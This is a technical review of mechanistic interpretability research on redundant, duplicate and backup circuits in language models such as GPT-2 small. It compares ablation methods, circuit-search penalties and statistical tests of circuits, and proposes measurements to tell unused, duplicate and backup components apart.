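*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses deletion. The task is to continue prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

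To test a set of edges, the researchers ran the model on the "flooded" prompt and gave those edges their values from the "inspected" prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the two prompts' score difference that this restores. They ranked edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.85. Then they deleted that circuit and repeated the search. In a separate test, they deleted only the 20 top-ranked edges.

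| Model | Edges in the circuit | Its faithfulness | Best after deleting the circuit | Best after deleting the top 20 edges | Whole model without the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | below 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

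After deletion, the search found nothing that came close to working. The top 20 edges also seem to be unusually important. The researchers removed other sets of 20 from the edges ranked 21 to 200, and even the most damaging set left a faithfulness of 0.58.

The last two columns are nearly the same because restoring every edge except the deleted ones puts the model in the same state as ablating the deleted edges in a normal run. At its largest size, the repeated search is therefore the same as the removal test. The repeated search adds information only if some smaller set of edges works better than all the remaining edges together, which can happen when components outside that set interfere.

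The shared-input problem may apply here too. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and the edge from the input to the first MLP layer is among the most important in the circuits. Cutting that edge could disable several later routes. The result is good evidence against a compact alternative that avoids the deleted edges, but not against later duplicates that depend on those edges.

The paper acknowledges that its test could miss a backup that appears only with a different objective, different prompts or a much larger set of edges. In its transfer tests, the researchers changed both the sentences and the expected continuations, which were now named entities. The full models were still right 84 to 94% of the time, but the original circuits were right only 5 to 52%. Other parts of the models must therefore handle some animacy judgements. Nobody tested whether those parts could also take over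 on the original prompts.

When only the continuations were changed, however, a new search found circuits that reached the 0.85 threshold in all four models, and 63 to 94% of their edges were already in the original circuits. The new circuits look more like adjusted descriptions of largely the same computation than like second circuits.

### Penalising reuse

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a penalty and reach the opposite conclusion, that one task can have many nearly separate circuits. (They are a different group from the one that sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates.) The paper challenges the assumption that each ability of a model depends on a unique or nearly unique mechanism, which it calls the functional anisotropy hypothesis.

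They start from DiscoGP, a learned-mask method that looks for circuits which still work when every other edge carries zero. Each edge e has an adjustable number l_e, and σ(l_e), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. After finding a circuit R, they search for another by minimising

L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap(R)

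L_fidelity is low when the circuit does the task alone, L_sparsity is low when it has few edges, and L_complete is low when the rest of the model can't do the task without it. The λ terms set how much each part counts. The new term is

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

where |E| is the number of edges in the whole model. Since L_sparsity is the same sum over all edges, reusing an edge from R costs λ_s + λ_o, while using a new one costs only λ_s. The search will still reuse an edge if replacing it would do enough harm to the other terms. The edges that survive the penalty are therefore likely to be the hardest to replace.

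For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each gave the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges, would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

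The paper reports that paired circuits overlap by 5.1 to 11.0% on other tasks, which include grammatical agreement and completing the documentation of Python functions. Without the penalty, the circuits found by two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5% on IOI and by 20 to 26% on the other tasks. The penalty therefore reduces overlap substantially, although even the unpenalised circuits are far from identical.

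Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran the penalised IOI search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, the circuits had 20 edges in common. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits are a small share of the 7,382 that appeared in at least one, partly because each added circuit can only shrink the common set and enlarge the combined one. Twenty random sets of the same size as these circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges. The number of common edges also stayed at 11 from the 16th run to the 20th, as we would expect if there were a small core.

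### What the shared edges do

Counting shared edges can understate how much circuits overlap in function, because it gives every edge the same weight. The 11 common edges that Chen, Jin and colleagues tested make up about 1% of a typical circuit, yet with only these edges running, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Removing them from the full model reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing.

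The results of removing a whole circuit also suggest that the intact model does not have two independent routes to the answer. Without the first circuit of the 4.1% pair, the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place, and that circuit is always right when it runs by itself. If the two routes were independent, removing one would have left the other working.

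The shared edges may be essential to both circuits, so that removing one circuit breaks the other. Alternatively, the second circuit may still work, but edges outside both circuits may overwhelm it. Running the second circuit alone without the 96 shared edges would help distinguish these explanations. If it failed, interference from edges outside both circuits could not be the cause.

A related experiment supports the first explanation. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed three common edges from the penalised circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. Only the circuits were running, so components outside them could not have interfered.

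Removing the same three edges from the full model also gave evidence of interference. Accuracy was about 31%, whereas a model that had only lost the information would guess and get about 50%. The model favoured the wrong name, so some of the remaining edges must push its output towards that name.

The search objective makes independent circuits hard to find because L_complete penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task. If the model had a separate duplicate of the circuit, it could still do the task with the circuit removed, which would raise the penalty. Two circuits that both pass the removal test are therefore unlikely to be mechanisms that the model can use independently.

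Chen, Jin and colleagues say their circuits differ from backup heads and the Hydra effect because the alternative circuits are already active in normal operation. A circuit's accuracy in isolation can't establish this, because isolating the circuit can activate a dormant backup.

Accuracy is also a loose standard because it measures only whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt would score 100%, even though the intact model's average is 3.56. The experiments show that many different sets of edges can produce the right choice, but not that GPT-2 small normally makes that choice in 20 separate ways.

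### The three-edge circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched exhaustively among the 11 common edges for the smallest working circuit. They found three edges that together produce the right name 86.7% of the time without the others. These edges run from the input to MLP layer 0, from MLP layer 0 to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

This result is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a type of head that normally attends to the correct name and lowers its logit.

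The paper doesn't resolve this, but the circuit's connections suggest an explanation. The circuit supplies only the head's value input, which carries the content that the head copies or suppresses, and not its query and key inputs, which determine where it attends. The head should therefore attend about equally to every word so far, and it lowers the logits of the words it reads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

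If this is right, the three-edge circuit succeeds by a method the intact model doesn't use. It would resemble the toy circuit {B} in the backup network, which reproduces the behaviour only because the test changes what B does.

On the full IOI task, the three edges look indispensable as a group. When Chen, Jin and colleagues barred the search from using them, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They argue that this result depends on treating IOI as a single task. The right name comes first in ABBA prompts, such as the one about Mary and John, and second in BABA prompts, such as "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to". When the researchers searched for a circuit for each order separately, they found successful ones without any of the three edges, using less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

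This reply is weaker than it seems, because separating the orders makes the task easier. A circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name if every prompt is ABBA, or the second if every prompt is BABA. Neither circuit needs to detect which name is repeated, which is what the IOI task is meant to test. Testing each circuit on the other order could rule out this shortcut. A circuit that identifies the repeated name should still work, while one that relies on position should choose the wrong name.

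The last experiment on these edges is harder to interpret. Chen, Jin and colleagues removed them from the otherwise intact model in every combination.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 to head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| MLP 0 to head 10.7, and head 10.7 to output | 31.6% |
| Input to MLP 0, and head 10.7 to output | 31.4% |
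| Input to MLP 0, and MLP 0 to head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The edges form a chain, so cutting any one of them breaks it. But cutting one edge does almost no damage, while cutting any two does nearly as much as cutting three. If the chain were all that mattered, one cut would do as much damage as three.

The interaction I is about 68 points for each pair, which would normally suggest that the two edges can replace each other. But these edges are successive links in a chain, and it is hard to see how a link from the input to MLP 0 could replace one from head 10.7 to the output. The edges could have other uses, since head 10.7 also affects the output through later layers, but that wouldn't obviously explain why all three pairs give nearly the same accuracy.

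The paper uses the table to argue that no single edge is indispensable, but it doesn't explain the pattern in its discussion or its appendices on the experiments. An independent rerun would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the result, because an error in how the ablations combine could also produce it.

### Other search methods and stricter targets

To show that the variety isn't unique to DiscoGP, Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the IOI search with ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask. They changed the order in which ACDC tests the heads within each layer. For Edge Pruning, they changed the random seed and compared the objective of matching the full model's output distribution with that of getting the task right.

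| Search | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Share of the average circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, other edges at corrupted-input values | 353 | 174 | 49% | 90.8% |
| ACDC, other edges at zero | 2,195 | 302 | 14% | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the full output | 499 | 226 | 45% | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, task only | 320 | 35 | 11% | 98.7% |

These results confirm that the returned circuit depends on arbitrary choices. In two of the four cases, however, nearly half of an average circuit appeared every time. Both of those searches used replacement values from corrupted inputs and were designed to match the full output, whereas the search that returned the three-edge circuit sets everything else to zero and checks only performance on the task.

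For Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% when the search matched the full output and by 6.4% when it used the task alone. On the Python task, the figures were 34% and 11%. Chen, Jin and colleagues think the greater consistency from matching the full output is only apparent. They attribute it to edges that the search keeps because they preserve the general output, not because they perform the task.

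That is plausible, since a circuit that matches the whole distribution has to make names likely, and the edges that do this could appear in every such circuit. Another possible explanation is that the extra variety under the task objective consists partly of circuits that reach the right answer in ways the model doesn't. Many sets of edges can put one name slightly ahead of another, but far fewer can do so with the model's usual confidence. Requiring circuits to match the size of the logit difference, but not the rest of the distribution, would be a useful intermediate test.

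The researchers also ran EAP, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, on prompts that differed only in the names. Larger circuits overlapped less than smaller ones. This shows that EAP is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. But its circuits performed the task poorly, so they are weak evidence that the network has several mechanisms that can do the task.

### Why many sets of edges can give the same answer

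Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output and the contributions add up. Finding two circuits with the same output is then a subset-sum problem, where the goal is to find two sets of edges whose contributions have nearly the same total. If there are more sets than distinguishable totals, at least two sets must have totals that can't be told apart.

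For example, suppose a model has 20 edges, each contributing between 0 and 1 to the logit difference on one prompt. There are 184,756 ways to choose a set of ten edges. Each set's total lies between 0 and 10, so rounding to the nearest 0.01 leaves at most 1,001 possible values. At least 185 sets must therefore round to the same value, and their totals differ by at most 0.01.

The argument then adds a condition to get circuits that share few edges. Only a limited number of sets can overlap heavily with any given set, so if more sets than that have the same rounded total, at least one of them overlaps only slightly with the given set.

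The guarantee weakens quickly as the requirements grow. If the ten edges have to match on two prompts, there are about a million possible pairs of rounded totals. That is more than the number of sets, so a match is no longer guaranteed.

The formal version covers every logit on every prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even if rounding left only two possible values per logit, the bound would allow 2^50,257 outputs on a single prompt. A model with about 32,500 edges has only 2^32,500 possible circuits. Real outputs vary much less than this worst case, so matching circuits may still be common, but the counting argument doesn't prove that they are.

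Two circuits can also match without either being faithful, since both could give the same wrong answer. The theorem therefore assumes that the pruned circuits' logits stay close to the full model's. If they differ by less than half the margin between the model's top answer and the runner-up, the answer can't change. This step is valid, but the theorem assumes much of what it is supposed to establish.

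Even where the argument holds, it doesn't imply that the model has several mechanisms. It assumes that contributions add, as at an ADDER gate. Many different sets of components can then each be enough to decide the answer, as with Yavuz's disjoint groups of neurons, even though none of them compensates for the loss of another. Each circuit partially describes the same sum.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

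In a small enough network, researchers can list the alternatives instead of searching for them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logic functions and counted the explanations that met the usual standards. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

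The researchers first listed every possible circuit, ran each one with everything else removed, and found 85 that always gave the correct output. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The researchers kept only readings that fitted the activations at every step, which left an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

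They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could implement it. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers of readings and matches, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

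Some of these counts exaggerate the variety. Circuits had to be accurate but didn't have to be minimal, so a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection counted as two. Méloux and colleagues also define incompatibility broadly, treating explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But in their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

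When one neuron can be read as either AND or OR, those are two descriptions of the same computation, because the neuron does the same arithmetic either way. The 85 circuits are closer to redundancy, since different parts of the network can produce XOR when the rest is removed. But this doesn't show that the parts operate separately in the intact network.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which were small enough to search completely, they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of them. This suggests that the problem extends beyond toy logic tasks, though the layers they could search were still tiny.

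### Different edges, same mechanism

Two circuits can share no edges and still carry out the same computation. Suppose head H uses the output of component M. H can read that output directly or from a later component N that passes it on. One circuit contains the edge from M to H, and the other contains the edges from M to N and from N to H, but both deliver the same information to H.

The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* overlap much more in their components than in their edges. The two IOI circuits that share 4.1% of their edges share 64.2% of their components. On the Python task, the figures are 11.0% and 93.0%. This overlap doesn't prove that the circuits do the same thing, because each one uses most of the model's components. Two random sets as large as those in the IOI pair would share about 54% by chance. Still, the circuits differ mainly in the connections they keep, and some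 of those connections could be interchangeable routes for the same signal.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also take the two circuits' different distributions of edges across layers as evidence that the circuits are organised differently. This difference rules out a trivial reshuffling of edges within each layer, but not the relay in the example, which adds an edge in a later layer without changing what H receives.

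*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study of "is" and "are" by Bayat Makou and colleagues, favours the interpretation that the circuits are a single mechanism. The models fail almost completely after losing these circuits, which fits that interpretation, but they would also fail this way if several different routes shared a bottleneck. To show that two circuits are one mechanism, researchers also need to compare what their components compute and check that the same interventions change both in the same way.

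## Telling unused, duplicate and backup components apart

A circuit may omit a component because the component is unused, duplicates something already in the circuit, or is a backup that starts working only after another component is removed. An omitted component may also make a small independent contribution or work against the answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases with four measurements, none of which is enough alone.

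The table gives the ideal result of each measurement. The primary component is the one the circuit includes for the job. If a component feeds a later component instead of the output, the direct-effect column refers to what it adds to the later component's input, before any cap.

| Component | Direct effect in the normal run | Remove it alone | Insert its normal value into a corrupted run | Remove it after the primary component has gone |
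|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | none | no change | no change | no change |
| Active duplicate | positive | little or no loss | the answer recovers | large loss |
| Dormant backup | near zero | little or no loss | little or no change | large loss |
| Additive contributor | positive | loss equal to its direct effect | partial recovery | same loss as when removed alone |
| Suppressor | negative | the answer gets stronger | the answer gets weaker | the answer gets stronger, or barely changes if the suppressor only responds to the primary component |

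### An order for the measurements

It makes sense to start with the undamaged network, because a removal is hard to interpret without knowing what each component was doing beforehand.

1. Measure every component's direct effect in the normal run. Negative values identify suppressors. Positive values separate duplicates and additive contributors from unused components and backups.
2. Insert each component's normal value into a corrupted run. This also separates duplicates from unused components and backups, and it works where a saturated gate hides the direct effect on the output. It can miss a component that needs another input which the corrupted run lacks.
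3. Remove each active component by itself. This separates additive contributors, whose removal costs their full direct effect, from duplicates, whose removal costs much less.
4. Remove the primary component and its known duplicates, keep them out, and measure all the direct effects again. A component that goes from near zero to clearly positive is a candidate backup, and removing it too should do serious damage. Only this step separates backups from unused components.

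A small loss in step 3 can mean either that the removed component has a dormant backup or that it has an active duplicate. To tell which, researchers need to record what the other components contribute during the removal. If a component that had contributed almost nothing starts to contribute, the removed component had a backup. If the other components' contributions don't change, a duplicate was probably already active.

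Wang and colleagues used a version of step 4 when they repeated path patching without the name movers. One repetition may not be enough, since a second backup might start working only after the first is removed. Researchers can keep removing whatever takes over until the behaviour fails.

Many real components will fall between these categories. For example, a head that contributes 0.2 logits before researchers remove the primary component and 1.0 afterwards is partly a duplicate but mostly a backup. A component labeled "unused" may also still contribute on inputs or after removals that researchers didn't try.

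### When the metric saturates

A coarse metric such as accuracy can make additive contributors look like duplicates. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits: components A and B each add 3, and the rest of the network subtracts 2. Removing either component leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both puts the right answer 2 logits behind, so the model answers incorrectly.

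Removing either component alone doesn't lower accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 100 points, so the interaction I is 100 points, as it would be for perfect duplicates. The logit difference falls by 3 when either component is removed and by 6 when both are, so I is 0 by that measure. Neither component compensates for the other. Accuracy stays the same after one is removed because the original logit difference was just large enough to keep the correct answer ahead.

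Averaging over prompts doesn't remove the problem. If half the prompts have a lead of 8 instead of 4, removing one component still leaves accuracy at 100%, and removing both lowers it to 50%.

The control is to calculate I from the logit difference and use accuracy only to judge whether the damage matters in practice. If I is still positive, the saturation may be inside the network, for example because either of two heads can fully activate the same neuron on its own. Measuring that neuron would confirm this if removing one head lowers its input but leaves its output about the same.

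In the three-edge IOI circuit, cutting any one edge barely lowered accuracy, while cutting any two lowered it drastically. Saturated accuracy could explain part of this odd result. But if the losses simply added up, cutting the third edge should have lowered accuracy further, and it hardly did.

### When the replacement value does the damage

Ablating a component can both remove information and introduce false information, effects that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) calls deletion and spoofing. For example, replacing a name mover's output with its output on a sentence about Anna removes the information that the answer is "Mary", but also passes "Anna" to the rest of the network as the answer. Later components may then use the false name, or its conflict with other information may put them in a state that never occurred in training.

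Replacing a component's output removes the information it carried (deletion) and can also give later components misleading information (spoofing). Only the effect of deletion shows how much the model depends on the component. Spoofing can make an unimportant component look necessary, and it can also change later components' outputs in ways that look like self-repair. For example, LayerNorm rescaling depends partly on the replacement value.

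Li and Janson's solution is optimal ablation, which replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a\* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component's value fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. E averages over the task's inputs. The researchers set a to the component's mean, then adjust it by gradient descent.

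Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant does the least average damage of any replacement that ignores the input. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, and none of those does less damage than the optimal one. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove the same information about the input as the optimal constant does, so any additional damage they do must come from spoofing.

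Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This usually causes less conflict, because most of the sentence stays the same, but it requires suitable paired sentences.

| Ablation method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
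|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as necessary. The ranking of components also changed, so rescaling the results of zero ablation wouldn't correct them.

Optimal ablation reduces false claims of necessity, but it makes redundancy harder to detect by ablating one component at a time. In the toy backup network, where B = X(1 − A), the best constant for A is 0 if the inputs include both X = 0 and X = 1. That value turns B on whenever X = 1, so the output is always right and A appears not to matter. Because the method minimises the harm from ablation, it favours values that let backups take over.

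X also has to vary across the inputs. If X is always 1, the best constants for A and B can both be 1. Removing both components then does no damage, because the constants alone produce the right answer. If X is 0 on half the inputs, no pair of constants can be right more than half the time.

Researchers who remove components together should therefore find the best constants for that combination rather than reuse the ones found for single removals. This takes a lot of compute. Li and Janson note that ACDC and EAP can't search for circuits this way, because the best constants depend on which circuit is being tested.

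An easier control is to repeat the important removals with several kinds of replacement value. If each of two heads compensates for the other's removal under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities failed a check of this kind, because replacing their values with ones from similar questions barely changed the answers.

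### When a joint removal damages everything

Removing several components together may stop a behaviour because it damages most of the model's abilities. In that case, the loss of the behaviour isn't evidence that the components perform the same function.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how serious this problem can be. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. They used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They repeated this with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network.

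They then set one circuit at a time to zero. The specificity gap in the table is how much more accuracy a task lost, on average, without its own circuit than without another task's.

| Measurement | Attention heads and whole MLP layers | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
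| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

When the components were whole heads and layers, removing the circuit for one task damaged other tasks nearly as much as its own. The EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard index (the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits) of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the components in a circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

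MLP layers account for much of the overlap between circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Removing components like these can stop almost any behaviour.

Accuracy may hide some specificity because it can't fall below zero. If two removals both ruin the model, the gap in accuracy will be small even if one does more damage to the relevant computation. Still, Li and Subramani found the same pattern with mean ablation, and the neuron results show that their measure can detect a difference.

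One control when testing a group of components for redundancy is to remove the same number of components of the same types from outside the group. Li and Subramani did this, and for most tasks removing the circuit did clearly more damage. But the control is hard to arrange when a circuit includes most components of one type. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers. Over 90% of the components in its EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers, so a circuit of about 20 components leaves few MLP layers for comparison.

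The other control is to remove the same components and test the model on an unrelated task. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and removed the components that were in only one of them. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so the damage was mostly specific to addition. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on their own task, or more.

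The low reuse of neurons might mean that different neurons can do the same job on different examples, or equally that each neuron handles a narrower kind of example. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the neurons that are active on one example and checking whether neurons from another example's circuit start to contribute.

### Statistical tests of a whole circuit

The measurements so far apply to individual components, whereas *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests whether a whole circuit meets an ideal standard. Each of its three strict tests starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers accept unless the data give strong evidence against it.

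- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit has between a 40% and a 60% chance of scoring higher than the full model.
- Independence: when researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- Minimality: for every edge in the circuit, removing it changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge would, in over 90% of comparisons.

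All three null hypotheses describe a good circuit, so a circuit passes when the data don't reject them. The minimality comparison needs edges that presumably do nothing, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the edges that the path added.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the right circuit is known in advance. The other four come from trained models. The percentages are how often the circuit outscored the full model, and p is the probability of seeing at least as much dependence by chance.

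| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, calculating a proportion | pass (identical by design) | pass (p = 1.000) | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass (identical by design) | pass (p = 1.000) | pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | fail (3%) | pass (p = 0.669) | pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail (24%) | fail (p = 0.01) | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail (7%) | fail (p = 0.000) | fail |
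| Docstring, four-layer model | fail (10%) | fail (p = 0.01) | unclear |

The greater-than task is to complete a war's end date, and the docstring task is to predict the next variable name in a Python function's description. The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges stood out from random ones.

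A circuit that omits an active duplicate should fail the independence test. If the proposed circuit in the toy duplicate network is the path through A, B still copies X to the output after that path is removed, so the remaining network's score follows the intact model's exactly. The same circuit passes the equivalence and minimality tests, because A works alone and every edge on its path matters.

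Adding B to the circuit makes it pass the independence test but fail the minimality test, because removing either path alone changes nothing. A network with perfect duplicates therefore has no circuit that passes both tests. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality avoids this conflict because both duplicates pass it. When a circuit fails the stricter version, it is worth checking whether removing its "unnecessary" edges together has an effect before deleting them.

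Independence can fail even when the circuit omits no duplicate. A dormant backup may take over, or the remaining network may no longer do the task but still have scores that rise and fall with the model's, perhaps because some names are easier to predict than others. Checking the size and sign of the remaining network's logit difference would help, because a real duplicate should still favour the right answer.

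A circuit can pass the independence test and still be incomplete because, like the simpler removal test, it misses a duplicate that feeds a component inside the circuit. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their independence test misses a real dependence, so the induction circuit may have passed partly because the test lacked statistical power.

They add a looser test, called partial necessity, that compares the effect of removing a circuit with the effect of removing random circuits. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were the same size and came from the rest of the model. A circuit with a perfect duplicate outside it would fail this test too, because removing it would do no damage. But if the duplicate makes up for only part of the damage, the circuit can pass.

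For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than replacing every edge in the model with its value from a corrupted input. This may be because the corrupted run is roughly neutral between the answers, while a model without its circuit can favour the wrong one. Shi and colleagues didn't see this pattern with zero ablation, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it. In a redundancy study, a large loss from removing several components together can therefore come partly from the remaining components pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

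### Looking for inputs instead of doing damage

Researchers can avoid many of these confounds by looking for natural inputs on which the primary component is inactive but the model still produces the behaviour. If a suspected backup is active on those inputs and inactive when the primary component is active, it takes over in normal use as well as after an ablation.

To tell active duplicates from backups, researchers could run the model on varied prompts that require the same operation, such as copying a name, and keep the prompts it answers correctly. They could then sort these prompts by how much the primary component contributes. An active duplicate should contribute across the whole range, while a backup should contribute mainly on prompts where the primary component does not.

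This pattern is only a correlation, and the two components might instead specialise in different kinds of prompt, with neither able to replace the other. To test this, researchers can first remove the suspected backup. This should hurt the model's performance on prompts where the primary component is inactive, but not on prompts where it is active. Researchers can then disable the primary component on prompts where it is normally active. A backup should start to contribute, but a component that specialises in other prompts should not.

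This search will miss some backups. In the toy backup network, A is on whenever X = 1, so no natural input turns B on. But Rushing and Nanda observed that the IOI backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, which suggests the search could find real examples.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on modified IOI prompts. They added a short sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary was happy", just before "John gave a drink to". According to the published explanation, the circuit suppresses whichever name appears twice, so it should fail when both names do. They also wrote prompts that mention the correct name three times.

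| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Expanded circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | not applicable |
| Correct name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Correct name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The model still preferred the correct name on average, so a different mechanism might have taken over. Nainani and colleagues checked by repeating the original path-patching analysis on the new prompts and found no new name movers. The expanded circuits used the same 26 heads as the original, with 10 or 20 extra edges from the repeated mentions of the correct name.

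This is evidence that the model adapts by reusing the same heads, but it is a weak test for backups. The original name movers were still important on the new prompts, so a dormant backup had nothing to compensate for. The analysis also measured heads one at a time, which can miss duplicates. The name movers' attention changed more in the full model than in the isolated circuit, so sorting prompts by that attention might reveal some on which the name movers are nearly inactive.

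The study also found an ablation artefact. On the new prompts, the original circuit outperformed the full model, by a factor of more than 2.5 when the correct name appeared three times. Ablation had cut the routes for detecting that "Mary" was repeated, so the circuit could detect only the repetition of "John" and always suppressed "John", the incorrect answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. The artefact didn't appear on the original prompts, where only "John" repeats.

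If the corrupted prompt is also a sensible question with its own right answer, researchers can use it as a second test input and remove the same component on both prompts. If the model needs the component for only one question, the component is redundant only on the other, and a researcher who tested just one prompt would have misclassified it.

### Benchmarks with planted circuits

The best test of the whole procedure would be a network in which researchers had planted duplicate and backup components. Existing benchmarks with known circuits don't seem to include such a network.

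The two Tracr networks that Shi and colleagues tested show no sign of planted duplicates. Removing any single edge in their circuits had a larger effect than removing a random edge, which wouldn't happen if the circuit contained perfect duplicates. With the circuits removed, the model's scores had no detectable dependence on the intact model's scores, which argues against duplicates outside the circuits. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. Its training method discourages redundancy because it is meant to stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output.

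Nobody has a complete list of the components that can do natural tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. On benchmarks built from these tasks, a method that finds an extra duplicate may therefore score no better than one that misses it, and may score worse if the benchmark rewards small faithful circuits.

The closest examples of planted duplicates are the hand-built OR gates in the ACDC paper and in Chen and colleagues' work. These gates are tiny, and both inputs are active in the normal run, so they don't test whether a method can find a dormant backup.

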